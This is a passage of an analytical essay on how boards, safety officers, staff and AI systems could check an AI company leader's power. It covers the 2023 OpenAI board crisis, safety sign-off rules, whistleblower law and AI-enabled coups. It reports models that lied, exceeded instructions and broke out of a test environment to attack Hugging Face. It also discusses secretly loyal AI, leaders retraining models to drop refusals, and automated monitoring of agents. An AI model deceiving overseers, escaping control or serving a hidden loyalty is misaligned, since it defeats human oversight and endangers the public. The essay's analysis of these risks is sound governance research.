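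*Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* contains the terms, in messages to staff from Altman and Bret Taylor, the technology executive who became chair. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not, for the time being, their board seats, and the new directors promised an independent review. The outgoing directors thus won some concessions, though they failed to keep Altman from returning as chief executive.

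### Staff, money and machines

The directors had the legal right to choose OpenAI's leader, but they did not control the people, money and computers that the leader would need. Employees could resign, and they would lose little by doing so because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Their threat to resign was also believable because three senior researchers, whom Altman welcomed back in his message, had already left.

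Staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation but had not yet sent the money. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Microsoft was looking into compensating the staff it might hire. Heath quotes a message in which OpenAI's chief operating officer put the cost of buying out their equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares.

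These sums make it hard to read the letter simply as a judgment of Altman's honesty. But money does not explain everyone's signature. Sutskever, who had about $4 billion at stake, testified that he was not worried about losing his equity and that he changed sides because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed". Murati gave a similar reason. She described Altman in testimony as deceptive at times, but said she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among*, 2026).

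The board also could not easily have replaced Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by 2023 and supplied its computers. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce machines from its own AI teams. Musk's lawyers said in a court filing that the 2023 agreement also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, except for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities in all areas. Employees who moved to Microsoft could probably have continued much of their old work on the same machines.

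Nadella denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement. He said that Microsoft wanted stability and had only prepared to hire people in case they left OpenAI. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he complained that nobody on the board had warned Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, or could give him clear reasons afterwards. He also feared that Altman and Brockman would start a competitor or join one.

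Microsoft had sound commercial reasons to offer the jobs, but the offer also made the staff's threat far stronger. Murati clearly thought Nadella could help reverse the decision, since she told Altman that she was hoping Nadella could "help undo this".

Microsoft also had some say over the new board. In messages with Altman and others, Nadella objected to two possible directors because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors, and he suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views, and that the board was free to ignore his advice.

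Altman had some influence too. He had proposed Taylor as a director before the crisis, and McCauley testified that she doubted Taylor could be impartial about Altman. Taylor had apparently raised the same problem in an earlier interview, when he mentioned how long he had known Altman. But Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

In less than a week, a chief executive with no right to appoint directors had therefore helped decide who would supervise him. An independent keyholder is supposed to prevent that outcome.

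### The law firm's review

In December 2023 a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 and announced at the same time that Altman would rejoin the board.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman and that its public statement had accurately described its reasons. It concluded that the board dismissed him because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. But the firm also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the directors had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to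 answer. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

The finding about safety can be consistent with McCauley's testimony, even though three of her six incidents concerned safety reviews. A director can be alarmed at being misled about whether a review took place without believing that the product is dangerous. Fortune reported that Shear wrote at the time, "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety." But a keyholder who cannot trust what they hear about safety reviews still cannot judge which requests to refuse.

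The review was thorough, and its conclusions make neither side look good. But the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and he had already been back in charge for months. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes that OpenAI released only the summary. So outsiders could not check whether the evidence supported the claim that removal was unnecessary, and they learned most of the details only at the trial two years later.

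### Why the decision did not last

One explanation for why the directors gave way on Tuesday is that the structure was bound to fail. Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* quotes OpenAI's warning to investors that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so. In practice, the company needed enormous amounts of capital and computing, it paid its staff partly in shares, and its biggest investor was also a major customer. A nonprofit board could formally overrule all these interests, but it needed their cooperation every day.

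The board was not bound to lose, though there is much in the argument that it was. It lost partly because Murati and Sutskever, who had supplied most of its case, changed sides within days. Toner testified that Murati had seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that she had contributed to the decision. Toner said Murati had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow", without realising that her own stance would shape the outcome. Murati, then interim chief executive, could plausibly have told staff that weekend what she later told the court. Some would still have left, but it is much less clear whether 750 people would have threatened to.

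That points to the second explanation, that this board prepared badly. The directors dismissed Altman without a full inquiry, chose an interim leader who had not committed to their decision, and did not give Microsoft their side first. Sutskever worked with the employees every day but seriously misjudged them. He said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way", and he blamed the rush on the board's inexperience.

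The four directors who removed Altman had reason to keep their plans secret. Altman was also a director, and he would probably have heard about a careful inquiry among his subordinates. He might then have rallied support before the vote, or persuaded one of the four to change sides, which would have been enough to block his removal. Any keyholders who investigate a leader from inside the company face the same risk, because more thorough preparation makes the leader more likely to find out.

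But this does not excuse the directors' silence after Friday, when Altman already knew he had been fired. They could have published two or three specific incidents, such as the safety approvals and the undisclosed fund. Murati texted Altman on Sunday night that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons", so they were evidently able to list them. Perhaps they feared a lawsuit or wanted to protect their sources. Staff had to decide whether to back a leader they knew when nobody would explain the charge against him.

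On the third reading, staff and investors were right to resist. A handful of directors, whom no outsider had elected, dismissed a successful chief executive without hearing his side, partly on second-hand evidence, and then considered merging the company with a competitor. Employees had good reason to ask for an explanation. When they didn't get one, resigning was a lawful and peaceful way to object. Someone ought to be able to check a board that can put a major company and thousands of livelihoods at risk.

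This argument justifies the demand for reasons better than it justifies the outcome. In their letter, staff asked for Altman's return and the directors' resignations, not for an inquiry before a decision on his return. Most of those who signed had not seen the evidence, and many stood to lose a great deal of money if he did not come back. Nadella had not seen the evidence either, and he was protecting a $13 billion investment. The staff and Nadella were a powerful check on the board, but not one designed to find out whether the directors were right.

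Poor preparation best explains why the decision collapsed so quickly. Better preparation would not have fixed the board's structural weakness, because it would not have given the directors another source of computing or stopped Microsoft from hiring their staff. A better-prepared board might have survived the week and got a compromise, such as an inquiry while Altman stayed away. To survive for a year, it would have needed the support of enough employees and at least one large supplier of computing.

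### What the case means for a board with keys

The dispute was about candour and oversight and was not itself a power grab. Altman regained his job through negotiation, and his supporters used lawful means. He was not a controlling shareholder. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly said he holds no direct stake in OpenAI, although he confirmed an indirect one. Fears about power were in the background, since Murati texted him that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". But no director testified that they were trying to stop an unlawful plan.

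Dismissing a leader is also harder than refusing to sign. The board had to find a successor, keep the staff and reassure investors while the company kept running. A board that held keys to compute would only need to leave some machines idle to block a training run. No one would lose their job, and few employees would resign over a week's delay. In this respect, the OpenAI case makes a board's veto look weaker than it would be.

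Keys would still have been of limited use to those four directors. The machines belonged to Microsoft, so a lock on OpenAI's runs would not have covered a new team inside Microsoft unless Microsoft had agreed to the same lock. Altman could not dismiss directors, but by the end of the week three of the four who had voted against him had given up their seats to settle the dispute. Because a key works for whoever holds it, the departing directors' refusals would have lapsed once Taylor and Summers received keys along with their seats.

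Directors with clear proof of a power grab might succeed where OpenAI's board failed. Staff and Microsoft backed Altman in 2023, but employees who believed that their chief executive was planning a crime would have reason to side with the directors, and a company like Microsoft would risk prosecution if it helped carry it out. A court could also act on evidence of an illegal plan, whereas it would rarely second-guess a quarrel about candour.

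Insiders are unlikely to have proof in time. A leader who was plotting would describe the run as ordinary research and the directors' suspicions as a misunderstanding or a personal grudge, and most employees would have no way to tell whether that was true. The directors would then face a demand to produce specific evidence immediately and in public, which OpenAI's board could not do. The directors could meet that demand only if their sources were willing to repeat the evidence in front of colleagues while still working for the person they were accusing.

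## Officers and internal safety teams

Most of the people who could supply that evidence are senior officers and safety staff. They would also be better-informed keyholders than directors, because they run the tests, read the logs and often know what a training run is for. They might catch a disguised request that a part-time director would sign. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they can have real authority over a decision even though the chief executive has the formal right to make it.

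Formally, though, officers and safety teams are the weakest keyholders a company could choose. Most American employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. A chief executive can also move an awkward officer to another job, split a team among departments or give it too little computing power to do its work. The board may never vote on such a change, and outsiders may hear of it months later or not at all.

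### Who signs off on a dangerous model

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal panel that advises on safeguards, and the company's leadership is free to reject its advice. According to OpenAI, the panel can recommend release, more tests or stronger protections. In the *Preparedness Framework*, "leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and the same leadership appoints the panel. The board can reverse a decision but the panel cannot, so a release that the chief executive wanted would go ahead even if every panel member objected, unless the board stepped in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying this framework on 1 September 2026, two weeks after it had announced a revision.

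At Anthropic, one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Under the 2025 versions of that policy, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, so on paper the officer could block a release. Of the arrangements that these companies have made public, this is the closest to a safety officer's veto. But the policy did not protect the officer's job, and a chief executive who was refused could in principle have appointed someone else and asked again.

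Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the safety officer's post in 2024, AI Productivity reported. As a co-founder, he has a standing among staff and investors that a hired compliance officer lacks, which makes him harder to dismiss than most safety officers. He is also less independent than most, because he has a fortune in the company's shares and has worked beside its chief executive for years.

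A leader can also leave the officer in place and change the rule the officer enforces. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive told Semafor that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is a serious argument, and nothing suggests a darker motive, but an officer can no longer cite the old promise when refusing a training run. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current one, provides for regular risk reports and external review. OpenAI has also left itself room to relax its rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

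According to Google (2026), a committee called the Launch Review forum approves model releases at Google DeepMind, and there is also a council of Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. If a model has dangerous capabilities, staff must write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. According to ConductAtlas, which summarises the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, an "appropriate corporate governance body" has to approve the safety case before general release. That wording leaves unclear whether any safety officer has a vote or a veto. Frontier Risk's outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment. A committee may be harder to pressure than a single officer, but Google's management presumably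 chooses its members.

None of the three companies is publicly known to have a safety officer with a veto that the chief executive could not override or get around. Their sign-off rules also deal mostly with release, but a leader planning a power grab would want to run the strongest model inside the company, out of public view, and would not need to release it. The rules have begun to cover unreleased models. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at its Critical level, and Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it would extend safety cases to some large internal deployments.

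### Three closed teams and a disputed fourth

OpenAI closed three safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026. The best known was the superalignment team, which it set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised them a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and said it was integrating the work more deeply into the rest of its research.

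In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how well prepared the company and the world were for AI as capable as people. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving to do policy research with more independence, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready. OpenAI said it supported his decision, and it moved the team's members to other groups.

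OpenAI's mission alignment team lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that the team's members moved to other roles and its leader became the company's "chief futurist". A spokesperson attributed the closure to routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company.

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had also closed a fourth team, Preparedness, at the end of July. The team assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks. According to the newspaper, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock-market flotation. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the two sides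 agree on the arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are each responsible for a subject. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The change came weeks after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

These closures don't prove that OpenAI wanted to silence anyone. Young companies reorganise often, safety work may do more good inside the teams that build the models, and two of the closures followed a leader's departure. For a keyholder, the motive matters less than how easily the company closed the teams. Suppose OpenAI had given a key to the head of superalignment in 2023. By June 2024 that post no longer existed, and the same leadership would have decided who got the key next.

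A well-drafted threshold rule could keep a leader from gaining anything by closing a team. If the required number of signatures stays fixed, an empty seat has the same effect as a refusal. The leader would gain only by refilling the seat or lowering the threshold, and the rule could reserve both powers for someone else.

### The exit agreements

Staff who lose an argument inside a company can leave and tell the public, but for years OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged this. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep that promise secret, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth.

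Altman answered that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from the promise. Altman may well have signed without reading closely, as executives often do. But the agreements had still discouraged people who knew a great deal about the company's safety record from speaking out, whether or not any of its leaders had thought about that effect.

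Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements. It acknowledged this in July 2024, after questions in an online forum, and said that the people who had signed were free to raise safety concerns. That October it added a rule to its scaling policy that such clauses must not stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

### The model OpenAI did not release

Some recent evidence points the other way. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Jain said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had wanted this model, which was meant to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help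 (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

The decision came after OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time it had paused any part of development over safety. Its framework had committed it to pausing once a model reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards, and said monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It is unlikely to have accepted these burdens if its safety staff had no real influence.

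The fact that GPT-6.1 Astra stayed unreleased does not show that the staff had a veto. A veto is visible only when a leader wants to go ahead and cannot. The model would have stayed unreleased if Jain's team had the power to block it, but also if the team could only advise and Altman agreed. The surrounding facts favour agreement. OpenAI's rules give the final decision to the leadership, and no public account has Altman pressing for release and losing. Six weeks earlier he had defended the August slowdown, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes him as putting safety above "any company's momentum". OpenAI also gave up less by withholding this model than it might have, since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

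Leaders who usually follow their testers' advice give them real authority, and each time they do so publicly, a later override becomes more noticeable. But the testers keep that authority only as long as the leaders choose to listen.

The case is better evidence about product safety than about power grabs, because the tests measured whether the model lied and exceeded its orders. A chief executive has every reason to reject a model that does so, since it might do the same to the chief executive. A model suited to a power grab would follow its leader's orders faithfully and could look well behaved on the same tests. The interests of the testers and the leader would conflict only over such a model, and OpenAI's decision in September doesn't show what would happen then.

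The machinery for a veto already exists. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts the output of research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself goes down. To turn this into a veto, the company would need a rule, which the leader could not change, about whose decision counts and who must consent to a restart.

### Fraud and bank risk

Employees in other industries have faced the same problem for much longer. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales collected 216 cases of alleged fraud from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of them, although this was not their job, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission.

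Among the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, driven them to quit or significantly changed their responsibilities. Rewards made a large difference to whether people came forward. American law lets a person who exposes fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Such suits are common in health care because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

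The study covers only frauds that somebody discovered, so it cannot show how many employees knew and kept quiet. The industries also differ in more than their rewards. The findings are also harder to apply to keyholders because these employees exposed frauds already under way. Late exposure can still recover money and punish the guilty, but it is much less useful against a leader who already controls the institutions that would do the punishing.

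Evidence from banks is more encouraging for internal keyholders. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored about seventy large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and earned a lot relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee had experienced members and met often. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better share returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

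Caution may explain part of this result, because a cautious bank is likely both to appoint a powerful risk officer and to avoid dangerous loans. The result also concerns ordinary risk-taking, where the chief executive normally wants the bank to survive and can be persuaded. It is still good evidence that rank and access to the board matter, even for an officer who can be overruled.

Senior rank has not protected everyone who raised concerns. Paul Moore, former head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that the chief executive had dismissed him after he warned that the bank was growing too fast. The former chief executive attributed Moore's departure to a reorganisation, and the accounting firm KPMG had reviewed Moore's claims and rejected them. By the time Moore testified, HBOS had collapsed and been rescued.

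European law has since made such dismissals harder. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, a bank may not remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role. An AI company could copy the rule and let only its independent directors dismiss, reassign or cut the pay of a safety officer who holds a key. The chief executive could then no longer remove the officer alone, but a controlling shareholder still could by first replacing the directors.

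### What whistleblower law adds

An officer who cannot stop a run may still be able to report it. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety and transparency that took effect on 1 January 2026, gives special whistleblower protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That description fits safety testers well, but it leaves out many of the engineers who might notice a suspicious run first. Those engineers have to rely on California's general labour law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities.

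Covered employees can report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The act does not list journalists. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A developer may not punish an employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent it, so an agreement like OpenAI's old one could not lawfully stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general.

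An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask for an injunction and recover legal fees if they win. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. This demanding standard makes it harder to use the common defence that a dismissal was only part of a reorganisation. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director accused in a report. The act does not offer whistleblowers a share of fines or settlements, which encourages people to come forward in health care.

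The act's definition of catastrophic risk may not cover a power grab. It requires a model to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, escaping its developer's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a chief executive personally directs an obedient model to take control of a company or a government, the model might do none of these things.

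The other ground for a protected report, a breach of the act itself, may be more useful. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If the framework contained a threshold rule, a leader who evaded the keyholders would be breaking the law, and a safety officer could report it under protection. It would matter which document held the rule, because OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal compliance and keeps practices that may go beyond what the law requires in a separate *Preparedness Framework*.

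These protections cover people who speak up but don't give them the power to stop a run. By the time a court ordered a company to reinstate a safety officer, the run the officer objected to could already have finished. The leader could also avoid breaking the published rule by deleting it first. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons, so the leader could complete a three-week run before disclosing that the keyholders no longer hold keys.

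## Staff refusal, and what changes when AI does the work

A leader who can replace any one keyholder may still be unable to replace everyone. The leader can appoint a new safety officer if the current one refuses to sign, but if most of the engineers refuse to work, dismissing them would not get the run done. Staff can also have formal power, such as the special voting shares that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for employees, but their main leverage over a leader is that the work stops without them.

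### Why a workforce is harder to replace than an officer

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history. One of its examples shows that individual refusals can fail when a leader needs only one person to comply and can keep asking. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy also refused and left, but the next official in line carried out the order.

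A leader who needs thousands of people to comply cannot work down a list like this. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through much of society. The soldiers could give orders, but the country did not function well without everyone else's cooperation.

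But collective refusal is hard to organise. Davidson draws on a study of military coups by Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince each officer that the others have already joined. One tactic is to gather the senior commanders, announce that they have all agreed, and count on nobody objecting. Employees have a similar problem, because anyone who refuses alone may lose their job but would risk much less if 700 colleagues refused too.

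OpenAI staff overcame this problem with their 2023 letter, but they used their power to bring back a chief executive, not to restrain one. Large numbers of employees can still act together. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean forum summary, reports that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. However, signing a statement is much easier than refusing to work.

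### How AI workers could remove the need for staff

Davidson and his co-authors argue that advanced AI would let a leader do without this cooperation. They begin with the point that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to automate their own research, since faster progress brings money and a lead over rivals, and that executives have wide freedom over how they run their companies. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, for example, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", which means using each version of its model, Claude, to help build the next. In his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

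The resulting workforce could be enormous. Forethought estimates that the largest AI company could have about 10²³ operations per second of computing power by 2030. Estimates of a human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI systems used computing power as efficiently as brains do, the company could run between one million and ten billion of them. They could also work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an American employee works about 1,800.

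The authors do not expect AI systems to obey leaders unquestioningly by default, and they think there will be pressure to make the systems respect laws and ethical norms. But they describe how that pressure could fail inside a company. In their example, a developer builds a system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management persuades the company that these would hurt productivity. The system then follows unethical but legal orders, which could include building secret loyalties into the next model.

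It is also hard to write rules for when an AI system should disobey a chief executive. Laws, company policies and moral norms often conflict, and the system may know too little about the situation to judge whether an order is lawful.

Some human refusals would still matter. Until robots can do physical work, people have to repair the data centres and keep them supplied with power and chips. A leader trying to take over a state would also need its soldiers and officials, or the AI systems that had replaced them, to help or stand aside. Inside the company, the people who review what the AI does and those who can change how it behaves would matter most.

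But these people would have to do more than refuse to take part. Davidson thinks a plotter might succeed with only 10% of a country's military AI systems secretly loyal to them, if the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Similarly, an engineer at a company who quietly declines to help does not stop a run that AI agents can finish without them.

### How much of the work AI does now

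Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports two figures from Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 for its stock-market flotation. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly "direct and review" Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

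The filing does not define a contribution, which could be a single line or a large set of changes, or give the amount of code that goes into use without human revision. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports an earlier Anthropic figure that engineers shipped eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024. Either output rose more than fivefold within a few months, or the two figures measure different things.

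Research has sped up much less than coding. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. If 45 times as much code comes with only twice the rate of progress, something other than writing code must be holding research back, and human decisions and checking are probably part of it. Outsiders cannot examine this closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

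A better measure of staff power is how much of a task AI can do between human decisions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude model grade the level of automation. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and AI, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

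People also still make most of the larger choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool and found that people typically decided what to do, while Claude decided how to do it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue. The gap is narrowing for smaller research decisions. In an internal test at difficult points in real research, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

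This division of labour protects ordinary research from bad AI judgment better than it protects a company from its leader. A leader planning a power grab already has a goal and needs other people mainly to carry it out, which is the part of the work that AI is taking over first.

### A walkout at two companies

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why the share of work that AI does can be misleading. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff and normally does 100 units of work a week. It needs 40 of these units to keep its machines and services running, and can fall 60 units behind on this essential work before it has to stop. Then 900 people leave, and those who remain put essential work first.

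In one version of the company, people do 95 units of work and AI does 5. In the other, people do 10 and AI does 90. At first, people direct and check all the AI's work in both versions, so a tenth of the staff can direct and check only a tenth of that work.

| Who does the work | Checking of AI work after the walkout | Weekly output | Time until the company stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do 95% | As before | 10 units | 2 weeks |
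| People do 95% | None | 14.5 units | 2.4 weeks |
| AI does 90% | As before | 10 units | 2 weeks |
| AI does 90% | A quarter as much per task | 37 units | 20 weeks |
| AI does 90% | None | 91 units | It need not stop |

With full checking, both companies produce 10 units a week, fall 30 units further behind each week and stop after two weeks. The automated company's staff keep all their power even though AI does 90% of the work, but that power depends on the leader wanting the work checked. Cutting checking to a quarter of its former level gains the leader 18 weeks, and dropping it altogether lets the leader do without the staff. At the other company, dropping the checks gains only a few days.

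The company that relies on people could not hire fast enough to keep running. At 50 recruits a week, it would need 18 weeks to replace everyone who left. It would stop after about two and a half weeks, even if the recruits arrived steadily and did a full share of the work from their first day. The automated company that cut its checks to a quarter could replace all 900 before it had to stop.

The calculation leaves out the harm from unchecked work, which could include crashes and security holes. It also treats all staff as equally useful, although losing a few key engineers might halt a company sooner. A leader trying to build a lasting business would have good reason to keep the checks, but one who needed the machines for only a few more weeks might accept the errors.

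Real companies are somewhere between these cases. People at Anthropic still direct and review the work, so a walkout would probably do serious damage today. But the company has automated much of its monitoring of AI agents. It had about 30,000 agents on its main research platform at any one time in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and only about 50 of these go to human reviewers, according to IT之家. With so little human review, staff may not find out when agents are doing something they would have refused to do themselves.

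### Training AI systems to refuse

AI workers do not have to obey every order, however. Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law, and train those that do AI research to refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert a secret loyalty. A developer could also have the systems report such orders to several parties at once, such as the independent directors, the safety team and a regulator, so that no single recipient could suppress the report.

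In some ways, an AI system would make a better internal check than a person. It sees the instructions it is given, whereas a director may hear of them months later. It has no salary or shares to lose. Thousands of copies could refuse together, whereas employees struggle to find out what their colleagues will do. Anthropic already screens every action its agents take on its main platform before they carry it out. In August its system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Anthropic built this screening to catch dangerous behaviour by agents, not improper orders from executives, but it suggests that automatic checks can work at a very large scale.

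An AI that refuses only illegal orders would still follow harmful orders that are legal. A leader could also deceive the system. Forethought warns that people can give AI systems false information about recent events or retrain them on false claims. A leader could also divide a plan into tasks that each look harmless. Since copies of one model share its weaknesses, a deception that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. Under a threshold rule, 30,000 agents running the same model are therefore closer to one keyholder than to 30,000.

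An AI system that reports suspected wrongdoing could misunderstand a lawful project and accuse innocent people or send trade secrets outside the company. Executives would therefore have legitimate reasons to narrow the rules on reporting, whatever their other motives.

The larger difficulty is that a leader who controls training can order a version that does not refuse and replace every existing copy with it. The leader could also switch to another model, or remove the regulator from the list of those who receive reports. This is a form of appointing power, and it works faster on AI systems than on people because the leader does not have to recruit thousands of replacements. If the leader can order the retraining of an AI system that holds a key, that system's seat is dependent, however firmly the current version refuses.

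Forethought notes that existing models might detect and oppose the first attempt to create a secretly loyal successor, so that attempt may be the hardest. Refusal training is therefore most useful if a company adopts it early, while people still do enough of the work to notice an attempt to undo it.

A company could also require several keyholders to approve any change to the refusal rules, the screening system or the list of recipients. The AI's refusals would then be as secure as those keyholders' jobs. If the leader appoints the keyholders, he or she can replace them and then retrain the AI.

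Outside testers could at least check whether the version in use still refuses unlawful orders. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. These evaluators could test the agents with unlawful orders and receive the agents' reports of real ones, as long as the company's leaders could not remove the evaluators.

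## Controlling shareholders

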